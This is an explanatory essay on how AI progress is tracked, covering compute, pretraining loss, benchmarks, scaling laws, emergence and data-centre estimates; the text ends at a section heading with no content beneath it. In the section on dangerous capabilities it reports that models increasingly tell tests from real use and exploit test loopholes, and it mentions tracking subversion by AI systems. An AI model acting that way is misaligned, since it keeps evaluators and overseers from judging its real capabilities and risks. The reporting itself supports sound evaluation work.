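# Can AI progress be tracked? The indicators in use and how far each can warn of dangerous capabilities

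## What tracking AI progress means and what can be measured

Tracking AI progress means using observable quantities, called indicators, to judge how capable AI is, how fast it is improving and what it may soon be able to do. Examples of indicators are the number of chips in a data centre and a score on a mathematics test. Governments use indicators to decide when rules should apply, companies use them to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, and investors use them to judge whether a data centre will pay for itself. Some people doubt that tracking helps much with predicting the future, because they think nobody can know in advance how AI will progress.

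Most tracking of AI progress focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as answering questions, writing programs, summarising documents and operating a computer. A model's capability is what it can do with suitable instructions, tools and effort, even if it doesn't usually do it. An employer may care more about how the model usually performs, but someone worried about misuse has to consider the most a skilled user could get it to do.

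### How developers make and use a frontier model

Most indicators cover only some stages of a model's life. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts helped to produce, describes these stages (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

Developers first collect and clean a very large amount of data, much of it from the internet. They then begin pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. The model is a network of adjustable numbers, or weights. When it predicts badly, the training procedure changes the weights slightly, and it repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Two indicators come from this stage. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, written FLOP, and for many models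 pretraining accounts for most of it. Pretraining loss is the pretrained model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale.

Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is awkward to use. Further training on chosen examples improves it in particular fields. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model receives rewards for good results on tasks. The rewards may come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers usually alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification.

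Researchers disagree somewhat about how much each training stage contributes to a model's final capabilities, and the answer affects which indicators deserve attention. Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of OpenAI, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that pretraining produces the intelligence and that most other methods harness it. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. But he points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so two models with the same pretraining loss could differ a good deal by the time people use them.

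A model's capabilities can also improve after its initial training. Inference compute is the amount of computation a trained model uses to respond to a request. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and letting them do so for longer can improve the answer without new training. Developers also connect models to tools such as a web browser, a memory store or a command line. The software that makes these connections is called scaffolding, and a model that uses it to pursue a goal over many steps is called an agent. Developers continue to add tools, data and rounds of training after release, so a product may be more capable a year later than it was at launch.

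A figure for training compute leaves out most of this later work. It can also mislead about models made by distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student gains abilities from the teacher, but its compute figure doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher. A test of the finished system measures the combined effect of every stage but doesn't show which stage produced an improvement.

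### Four questions

Arguments about whether AI progress is "trackable" often run together four different questions:

- How capable are models now?
- How fast are they improving?
- When will they reach a given level?
- Is a specific dangerous capability near?

An indicator may measure the present level of AI capability well but the speed of improvement badly, or the reverse. A test that overstates every model's score by ten points is wrong about the present level, but it may still give a fair picture of speed because the error cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's. A careful study of programmers at one firm can show what AI contributes to real work there at the time, but it can't show how fast AI is improving unless someone repeats it under similar conditions.

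*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) lists what is needed, beyond a set of scores, to forecast when AI will reach a given level: an exact definition of the target, an axis along which to measure progress (such as calendar time or training compute), and a rule for deciding that a model has crossed the threshold. Small differences in assumptions can shift the forecast by a year or more. Suppose the best model scores 40 on a test, scores rise by 10 points a year, and a forecaster treats 80 as the level that matters. The model would reach that level in four years. If scores rise by 15 points a year instead, it would take less than three years. If the rate stays at 10 points but the level that matters is 90, it would take five. All three forecasts assume that the rate will hold.

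The hardest of these questions to answer is whether AI is close to a dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or helping people with only basic technical training make and use a biological weapon.

General measures are a poor guide to particular skills. Bengio and colleagues call frontier models "jagged" because they do well on some difficult tasks and fail at others that look easier. An average over many tests can rise smoothly without showing when a particular ability appears. Evaluators therefore have to decide in advance which capability to look for and build a test for it.

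Testers can seldom run that test for real. They can't, for example, give a novice a pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes one substitute, a threat simulation. Novices attempt a simulated version of the core steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and the testers measure how much the model raises the success rate. How informative the result is depends on how closely the simulation resembles an actual attack and how closely the novices resemble actual attackers.

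If a model completes a task in a sound test, it has the capability being tested. Failure is weaker evidence, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions, more time or a different tool. Getting a model to show its best performance is called elicitation, and a reassuring result is only as reliable as the elicitation behind it. Bengio and colleagues add that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

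Even thorough testing describes the model at one moment. In *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, raises the possibility that models could improve at a task through repeated attempts while in use. Tests before release would then set no upper limit on what they can do. Epoch AI also notes that a feat requiring an impractical amount of inference compute may soon become affordable. Saying that a model is "near" a capability is also imprecise, because a model that fails a simulation might be several years from succeeding at it, or only one release. An estimate that is six months late is a nuisance for an investor, but it may be useless to a government that needs those six months to prepare defences.

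### The kinds of indicator

The indicators in use fall into six groups, according to where the evidence comes from.

| Group | What people observe | What it covers | When it becomes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Computing power, chips, spending | The resources behind training and use | Often months or years before a model appears |
| Internal measures | Pretraining loss | Pretraining only | During training, mostly inside the company |
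| Test results | Benchmark scores, length of tasks completed, tests for dangerous capabilities | A model in a chosen setup | Usually around release |
| Behaviour in the world | Field studies, use at work, incidents | The model, its tools and the people around it | After people have begun to use it |
| Company records | AI's share of research work, staff time, allocation of compute | Use inside the company, including of unreleased models | When the company chooses or has to publish |
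| Expert judgement | Surveys and forecasts | Whatever the experts take into account | At any time |

Inputs such as compute are comparatively easy to count, but counting them does not directly measure capabilities. The performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute depends on algorithmic efficiency, which is how little compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. When efficiency improves, a smaller training run can match an older, larger one, and a chart of compute alone will not show the gain.

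Test results make up most of the public record of AI progress. The most common test is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, so they are well suited to measuring how fast AI is improving. However, performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in real settings, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Evidence from real-world use avoids this problem but is harder to interpret. If a firm's output rises after it adopts an AI tool, the cause may be the model, the staff, the way managers reorganised the work, or something unrelated.

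Company records matter most for the concern that AI may come to carry out AI research and so speed up its own development, because much of this would happen where outsiders cannot see it. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks may not reflect how far real research has been automated, or whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety. They propose that companies track, among other things, how research spending is split between capital and labour, how researchers spend their time, and incidents of subversion by AI systems. Anthropic has published figures along these lines in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how it uses its computing power. Such records measure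 the automation of research more directly than anything an outsider can collect, but they are hard to check, and a company that publishes them voluntarily can stop.

Unlike the other indicators, expert judgement has no measuring instrument of its own. Experts combine evidence from compute and benchmarks with their own experience of models. This can be valuable, since someone has to weigh the evidence that no formula covers. But a survey may agree with a benchmark trend only because the experts had already seen that trend.

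### Leading and lagging indicators

Economists distinguish leading indicators, which change before the thing of interest and so are the kind needed for a warning, from lagging indicators, which change after it. Housing permits are a leading indicator of construction, while unemployment tends to lag behind a recession.

Whether an AI indicator leads or lags depends on what it is supposed to indicate. A score on a programming test comes after the training run that made it possible, but it may come well before any change in the market for programmers. Epoch AI suggests that a comprehensive set of benchmarks for AI research tasks would be a leading indicator of runaway improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Two obstacles are that the most important research takes place inside companies and that realistic tests use a lot of expensive computing power. Investment leads because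 it pays for the chips of future models, but part of it lags because investors also respond to the success of existing models.

Earlier evidence generally requires more inference. An order for chips may come years before the model that runs on them, and nobody can tell from the order whether that model will be good at chemistry. A report of an actual attack leaves much less to infer, but the harm has already happened. Pretraining loss and tests of unfinished models lie in between, though outsiders rarely see them in time. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts about AI that would match people across most intellectual work, the field lacks real-time indicators that would give early warning of rapid gains, and needs leading indicators beyond raw compute and benchmark scores.

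### What a score belongs to

News reports often attach a score to a model as if it were a fixed property, like a person's height. In practice the score belongs to the model together with everything the testers did. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, accordingly defined an "evaluation" in one of its calls for proposals as the complete process of measuring performance, test conditions included. Costa puts the point as an equation, which in simplified form reads:

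score = f(ability of the model; test version, setup, compute budget, scoring method) + error

The setup consists of the prompt (the instructions the model receives) and any tools and scaffolding. The compute budget limits how long the model may work, usually in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The scoring method specifies who or what marks the answers, and by what rule. The error term accounts for chance, since a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Costa's full version also records the date, because a company may alter a model without changing its name. People want to know the ability on the right, but they can observe only the score on the left and have to infer the ability from it. That ability may consist of several abilities that no single number describes.

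An invented example shows how much a score can rise without any change to the model. In January a company releases a model, and testers give it 100 programming tasks, with one attempt and a limit of 200,000 tokens per task. It solves 40. In June a second team runs the same test with a limit of two million tokens per task. The model now solves 15 more tasks, on which it had previously run out of tokens, so its score is 55%. In September the test's developers discover that ten of the unsolved tasks contain mistakes that make them impossible, and remove them. The score becomes 55 out of 90, or 61%. Finally, a third team allows three attempts per task and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. That adds eight more, for 63 out of 90, or 70%. A chart of these results by date would show a rise from 40% to 70% within a year, caused entirely by changes to the test and how it was run.

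The same effect can hide real progress. If a new model can make good use of a long working time and the old one cannot, a test with a small compute budget may give them similar scores. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares a low score on a tight budget to that of a human expert tested under severe time pressure. The paper recommends reporting a curve of performance against inference compute, and comparing generations of models at matched budgets.

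Changes of test version need a different remedy, because the authors of a test cannot keep using tasks that are faulty or that every model now solves. The usual approach is to run some of the same models on both versions and estimate how the scores relate. In the simplest case, which Costa uses as a diagnostic, the relation is a straight line on a suitable scale:

new score = a + b × old score

If b equals 1, the new version shifts every model's score by the same amount, and the measured speed of progress doesn't change. If b is 1.2, every gap between models becomes 20% wider, and progress appears 20% faster from the changeover onward. With only a few models scored on both versions, the estimate of b is often too rough to tell these cases apart.

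## The argument that AI progress cannot be foreseen

People who say that nobody can foresee AI progress mean different things, and evidence against one claim may not count against the others. Some mean that particular skills appear without warning even while overall performance improves steadily. Some mean that nobody can tell from a model's pretraining loss which abilities it will have. Others expect that no sign of advanced AI will be clear enough for everyone to accept. Still others doubt that "capability" is a single quantity whose path could be predicted.

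### Smooth averages and sudden skills

Some things about a future model are predictable. Researchers train a series of small models, fit a formula to the results and use it to estimate how a much larger model will turn out. They call such a formula a scaling law. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a simple form:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the pretraining loss, C is the training compute, and a, b and c are constants that researchers estimate from the small models. The exponent b is negative, so loss falls as compute grows, but never below c, the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. Suppose that c is 1, that b is −0.1 and that a small model has a loss of 2.00. Ten times the compute brings the loss down to 1.79, a hundred times to 1.63 and a thousand times to 1.50. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the one before, but a developer can calculate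 the reduction in advance.

Fitting these laws is harder than it looks from the formula. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two most influential studies contradicted each other. A 2020 study found that developers should increase a model's parameters (its weights) much faster than its training data. A 2022 study found that the two should grow at the same rate, which implied that early language models had been trained on too little text. Lourie and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to poorly tuned training settings. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each model size, they could see no law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Even then, small errors compound when researchers extrapolate.

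A scaling law also can't be used to predict when a model will reach a given loss. It relates loss to compute for a fixed training method, and doesn't cover when a company will buy the compute or find a better method.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, makes the best-known case that AI progress can come as a surprise. The paper accepts that loss falls smoothly and that lower loss tends to go with better average performance across many tasks, but it points to specific skills that appeared abruptly. In OpenAI's GPT-3 series, every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. The model with 13 billion parameters managed 8%, and the one with 175 billion managed 80%. The series had no model between those last two sizes, so nobody could see how steep the climb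 was. The paper compares this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a particular day. Three-digit addition is a tiny part of everything a model learns to predict, so performance on it can change quickly while the average hardly moves.

Researchers came to call such skills emergent. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They argued that nobody can therefore predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models.

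### All-or-nothing scoring

Many of these jumps have a simpler explanation, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) set out in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* The answer to an addition problem is several tokens long, and the usual test gives a point only if every token is right. If p is the chance of getting one token right and n is the number of tokens, then roughly:

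accuracy = p^n

When a model's chance of getting each token right rises steadily, its accuracy on whole answers stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by counting the wrong tokens in each, the improvement was gradual instead of sudden. They also gave the models many more problems and found that even the small models did better than chance, which earlier tests had been too short to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks that had supplied many reported cases of emergence, over 92% of the cases appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

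The same arithmetic applies to any long task in which every step must succeed. The table shows the chance of completing the whole task if each step succeeds or fails independently.

| Success per step | 10-step task | 50-step task | 200-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | almost 0% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |

Raising a model's success rate per step from 90% to 99% looks like ordinary progress, even on ten-step tasks, but it takes the model from failing almost every 50-step task to completing more than half of them.

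Someone who had measured the success rate per step could have seen these jumps coming, but the jumps can still do harm. The owner of a computer network cares whether the whole attack works, and the chance of that rises from 0.5% to 61%. The early part of the curve is also easy to miss. At a success rate of 0.5%, a tester who runs 100 attempts has about a 60% chance of seeing no successes, and may conclude that the model lacks the capability. An attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a 61% success rate, because at 8%, twenty independent attempts give about an 80% chance of at least one success.

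On real tasks, an agent that notices and fixes its mistakes will do better than the formula predicts, and one that lacks a necessary skill will do worse, because it will fail at the same step every time, however good its average. Measuring progress per step also requires knowing what the steps are, and a model may find a shorter route that the testers didn't think of.

Schaeffer and colleagues said they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities, and later work suggests that scoring is only part of the explanation. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times with different random seeds, which change the starting weights and the order of the data. The task was to add numbers longer than any in the training examples. Models of the same size fell into two groups, those that had learned the task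 and those that had not. The groups remained distinct when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure of error. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but a chart with one run per size could show a leap.

They found a similar split when they reset the last layer of a small published language model and retrained it 80 times. With a version three times as large, every run succeeded. So the probability that a training run produces the skill changes smoothly, at least in these experiments. A company that trains one very large model sees only one outcome. Nobody has repeated the experiment at that size because it would cost too much, and luck may matter less there for skills that a large model can easily learn.

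### Predicting a chosen skill from smaller models

When OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, answered that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes the remark in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress between them came from training after pretraining.

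Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models pretrained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same perplexity (a measure of loss), even when they differ in size and design. Testing one such model therefore shows roughly what the others can do. But when a model is the first to reach a new level of loss, there is no tested model to compare it with, and a warning would be most useful for that model.

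To predict a model's performance before its training is finished, researchers have to extrapolate from weaker models. OpenAI did this for GPT-4. Shortly after training began, its researchers predicted the final loss very accurately from models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. Before training ended, they also registered predictions for HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python programs, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest.

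That was a real forecast of a useful skill, but it left out the 15 hardest problems, because the researchers could not estimate a success rate for problems that small models almost never solve. Those are the problems where a new ability would show up. The same report describes a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which earlier models had done worse as they grew, a trend that GPT-4 reversed.

Researchers dispute how often such predictions work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped, or followed no clear trend. Small changes in the experiment also affected the results. One test of common sense showed a clean trend in one study but an irregular one in another,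 which offered fewer answer choices. The 39% figure is probably too low as a general estimate, because it includes only tasks that fitted a simple linear form, and curves of other shapes may also be predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho also accept that better techniques may make more tasks predictable.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict. Suppose a larger model raises the probability it gives to the right answer from 20% to 30%, but raises the probability of one wrong answer from 10% to 40%. It now gets the question wrong, even though it gives the right answer a higher probability. Forecasters therefore have to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers too. On a set of school science questions, the probability of the right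 answer tracked compute closely for about 90% of the questions. The figure fell to 40% when the researchers compared that probability only with the other listed options. Switching to a continuous score, which had removed many apparent jumps in 2023, did not restore the lost predictability, so it doesn't always make forecasting easier.

Forecasts also become less reliable as the gap in compute grows between the models used to make them and the model being predicted. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted benchmark accuracy to within three percentage points on average, but for models with at most 6.7 times the compute, and it fitted its formula only to runs that had scored clearly above chance. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports useful forecasts on one benchmark across a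 gap of up to about a hundredfold, beyond which the estimates became unreliable. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaced the fixed formula with a neural network that learns from past training runs, which reduced the average error on 66 tasks from 3.56 to 1.99 percentage points. Even when the average error is low, the forecast can be far off for a single task on which performance jumps.

The most promising recent method deals directly with skills on which small models score zero. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave the small models help, for instance by showing them part of a worked solution. With enough help even a weak model gets some answers right, and its accuracy rises smoothly as the help increases. More help turned out to act much like more compute, so the researchers could fit both at once. In simplified form:

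accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

C is the logarithm of the compute, H is the amount of help, the three β's are estimated from the small models, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. To forecast a large model working alone, one enters its compute and sets H to zero.

Van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP to forecast how a model trained with 10^23, a thousand times as much, would score on a test of school mathematics. The large model scored 25.9%, and the forecast was within 3 points. A standard scaling law gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three tests, their method reduced the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

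The authors suggest that safety teams could use this method to estimate how much compute it would take to produce a dangerous capability. But the models they forecast already existed, and their main comparison excluded any test on which every model in a family scored zero. The method also needs either worked solutions or a stronger model to act as a teacher, and the school mathematics forecast used a stronger model. For a skill that no AI has yet, people would have to write the solutions, which may be difficult or unwise if the skill is making a weapon.

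Yudkowsky's remark is therefore too strong if it means that nobody can predict how a future model will do on a given test. It holds up better if it is about what the next model will be able to do in general, because all these methods start from a task that somebody has already chosen.

### Signs that nobody agrees on

Yudkowsky had made a different argument in 2017, about artificial general intelligence. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Among students who were alone, 75% responded, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. In Yudkowsky's reading, the students had enough evidence but were afraid of looking foolish. Visible smoke is a more reliable sign of fire than a ringing alarm, which may be false. The alarm gets people to leave anyway, because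 everyone knows that everyone else has heard it and so nobody is embarrassed to go.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" predicts that the signs of approaching advanced AI will all be ambiguous. Even inventors have misjudged how close they were to succeeding. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. Researchers tend to judge how far off an advance is by how hard their own work feels, and work at the frontier always feels hard. Milestones are also difficult to interpret. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess required less general intelligence than many had supposed.

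This claim is about agreement, and it could be true even if AI progress were perfectly measurable. Recent disputes support it. Mowshowitz took OpenAI's loss figures as further evidence that progress is accelerating, while the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve came from the way OpenAI had measured it. When Anthropic published a chart of how far AI had automated its work, some readers saw a coming intelligence explosion, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan replied that the chart did not imply one. People overreact to disappointments too. After the release of GPT-5 in 2025, interest grew in the view, held by Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor, that AI will change society gradually. The two were not pleased, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they asked how reliable people's evidence could be if an update to one product changed their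 minds.

People can act without such agreement, however. They obey fire alarms partly because they have practised, and a company can likewise decide in advance how it will respond to a certain test result. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This warning concerned only one capability, though, and only companies that had voluntarily committed to act on such a result were bound to do so.

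### One quantity or many

People who speak of the course of AI progress assume that it follows a single course. The jaggedness of AI capabilities that Bengio and colleagues described in February 2026 makes this doubtful. It is hard to place a system on a single scale if it can answer expert-level science questions but has trouble counting the objects in a picture.

Narayanan also argues that handing a task to AI doesn't guarantee that the task will be automated, that automating a task doesn't guarantee automating the whole process, and that automating the process doesn't guarantee faster progress. He notes that, by most measures, science as a whole has slowed even while individual researchers have become more productive. True progress, he says, "is not measurable as it happens" and becomes clear only in retrospect. Since he is writing about the progress of research, his argument is a reason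 to doubt that rising test scores can be used to predict how fast the world will change, but not to doubt that a test can measure a skill.

Skills tend to rise together, so a single number can be useful, but it is less reliable when models are trained on different data. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections of text and found that which collection looked better for a given task could depend on the text used to measure loss. A single scale may therefore describe one developer's models well but mislead in comparisons between developers.

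If capability consists of many quantities, researchers may still be able to track each one, but not a skill that nobody has thought of. Ganguli and colleagues warned in 2022 that because people can give AI models almost any input, some abilities stay unknown until someone happens to ask for them.

### Acting without a reliable forecast

People who agree that AI progress is hard to foresee disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky concludes that safety work should start early. He borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, nobody would think it sensible to wait before preparing. He adds that people who put off the work until some unspecified sign appears will probably put it off again when it does. Others conclude that governments should wait for better evidence, because rules for a danger that nobody understands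 are unlikely to address it.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

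If nobody can foresee AI progress, nobody can promise that a dangerous capability is ten years away, so uncertainty by itself does not favour waiting. The choice depends more on how much harm each mistake would do and how easily it could be undone. A duty to report test results is easy to repeal, whereas a ban on a whole line of research could do a good deal of damage before anyone lifted it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right and to build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligent AI could make matters worse if AI turns out to be a more ordinary technology. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says his framework applies unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves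 itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accordingly ask, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), for evidence on how likely such a discontinuity is.

Waiting for evidence is also less neutral than it sounds, because somebody has to decide how much is enough. In the 50-step example, a government that acts only once a model completes the whole task more than half the time will act when the success rate per step is already close to 99%. A government that acts when the model completes the whole task 8% of the time will act when the rate per step is 95%, but will sometimes act on a model that never gets much better. The extra time gained by acting earlier depends on how quickly the rate per step is rising, which cannot be measured with a single test.

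## Computing power, efficiency and investment

Compute is the earliest indicator available to governments. A company has to buy or rent chips before it trains a model, and it knows roughly how much compute training will take before anyone can test the model. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York therefore use compute to decide which models their rules cover. This works only if somebody can measure or estimate the compute, and if models trained with more of it are more capable.

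### Estimating the compute behind a model

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text used to train it, outsiders can use a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting operations. For every token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the weights takes about twice as many operations again. Many current models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the weights are active for any one token, so N should count only those. A model with 2×10^11 (200 billion) active parameters and 2×10^13 (20 trillion) training tokens needs:

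6 × (2×10^11) × (2×10^13) = 2.4×10^25 FLOP

Frontier developers now rarely publish either number. Outsiders can instead start from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of the time waiting for data and for each other. Nvidia's widely used H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so 25,000 of them running for 90 days at 40% utilisation would perform about 7.8×10^25 FLOP. The chip is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, and the same run would then total about 1.6×10^26 FLOP. An analyst who knew the chips and the dates exactly, but not the number format, could therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

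### Chips and data centres

Epoch AI maintains the most widely used public estimates. The table combines figures from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, with its estimates of the uncertainty in compute growth and the length of training runs.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× (90% interval 4× to 6×) |
| Cost of training | 3.5× |
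| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× |
| Length of frontier training runs, since 2020 | 1.4× |

Training compute has grown faster than chip sales partly because developers have trained for longer and partly because the leading companies have taken a larger share of the world's chips. Neither trend can continue indefinitely. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects frontier developers to reach that limit around 2027. It also estimates that leading companies still use less than half of the world's AI compute. Once their share is large, however, their compute can grow only about as fast as total chip production.

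Outsiders can also monitor data centres through satellite images, which show when builders clear a site, put up the walls and install cooling equipment. The number and size of the cooling units indicate roughly how much heat the site can remove, and therefore how much electricity it can use. Permits for gas turbines and backup generators often state their capacity, and utility filings may show how large a grid connection the owner wants. Analysts then divide the site's power by the power each chip needs to estimate how many chips it can run. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the server, network and cooling is included, so a one-gigawatt site could run about 700,000 of them. Newer chips do more work per kilowatt, so estimating the site's computing power also requires knowing which chips the owner bought.

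Data centre construction gives some advance notice of growth in computing power, since a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceX's AI division, is the largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of, with the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

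These figures measure a company's capacity but don't predict how the company will use it. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 operations in about two days, but its owner may instead use it for experiments or for answering customers' requests, or rent it out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute each developer uses, separately from how much it owns. Anthropic, for example, rents capacity from Google, so those chips don't count towards Google DeepMind's total.

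### What money and electricity can indicate

Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. This covers buildings, chips and equipment, most of which belong to large technology companies and cloud providers. AI developers also spend heavily on renting compute. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year.

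Spending is an imperfect guide even to the amount of compute, because the price of computing power falls unevenly. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chip counts are also an imperfect guide. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of the AI chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but that the total computing power of those shipments doubled because the newer chips were faster.

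Electricity use changes more slowly. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. That is growth of about 16% a year, and AI facilities account for roughly three quarters of the increase. The agency says delays in grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment limit growth. It also says that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can support, so an announced data centre is weaker evidence of future capacity than one already under construction.

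Investment is good evidence of what executives and investors expect and of how much compute will exist in a year or two, but much weaker evidence of what future models can do. An older analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million had increased the share of AI-written programs that worked from about 65% to 75%. On the same trend, $1 billion would bring about 80% and $1 trillion only 90%. But the best results at the time were already higher than that, because people had found better ways to use existing models.

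Whether heavy spending buys a lasting lead depends on the measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose training budget grows exponentially with one whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. On a test scored out of 100, the gap between them eventually closes because both approach full marks. On a measure that rises with the logarithm of compute, the richer developer's lead grows without limit. An engineer who needs an AI to complete one kind of short task reliably will eventually find the cheap model good enough, but one who wants it to handle ever longer tasks will keep preferring the expensive model. Similarly, if a dangerous capability requires only a fixed level of skill, cheap models will reach that level too, and watching only the biggest spenders will not be enough.

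### Legal thresholds and a moving target

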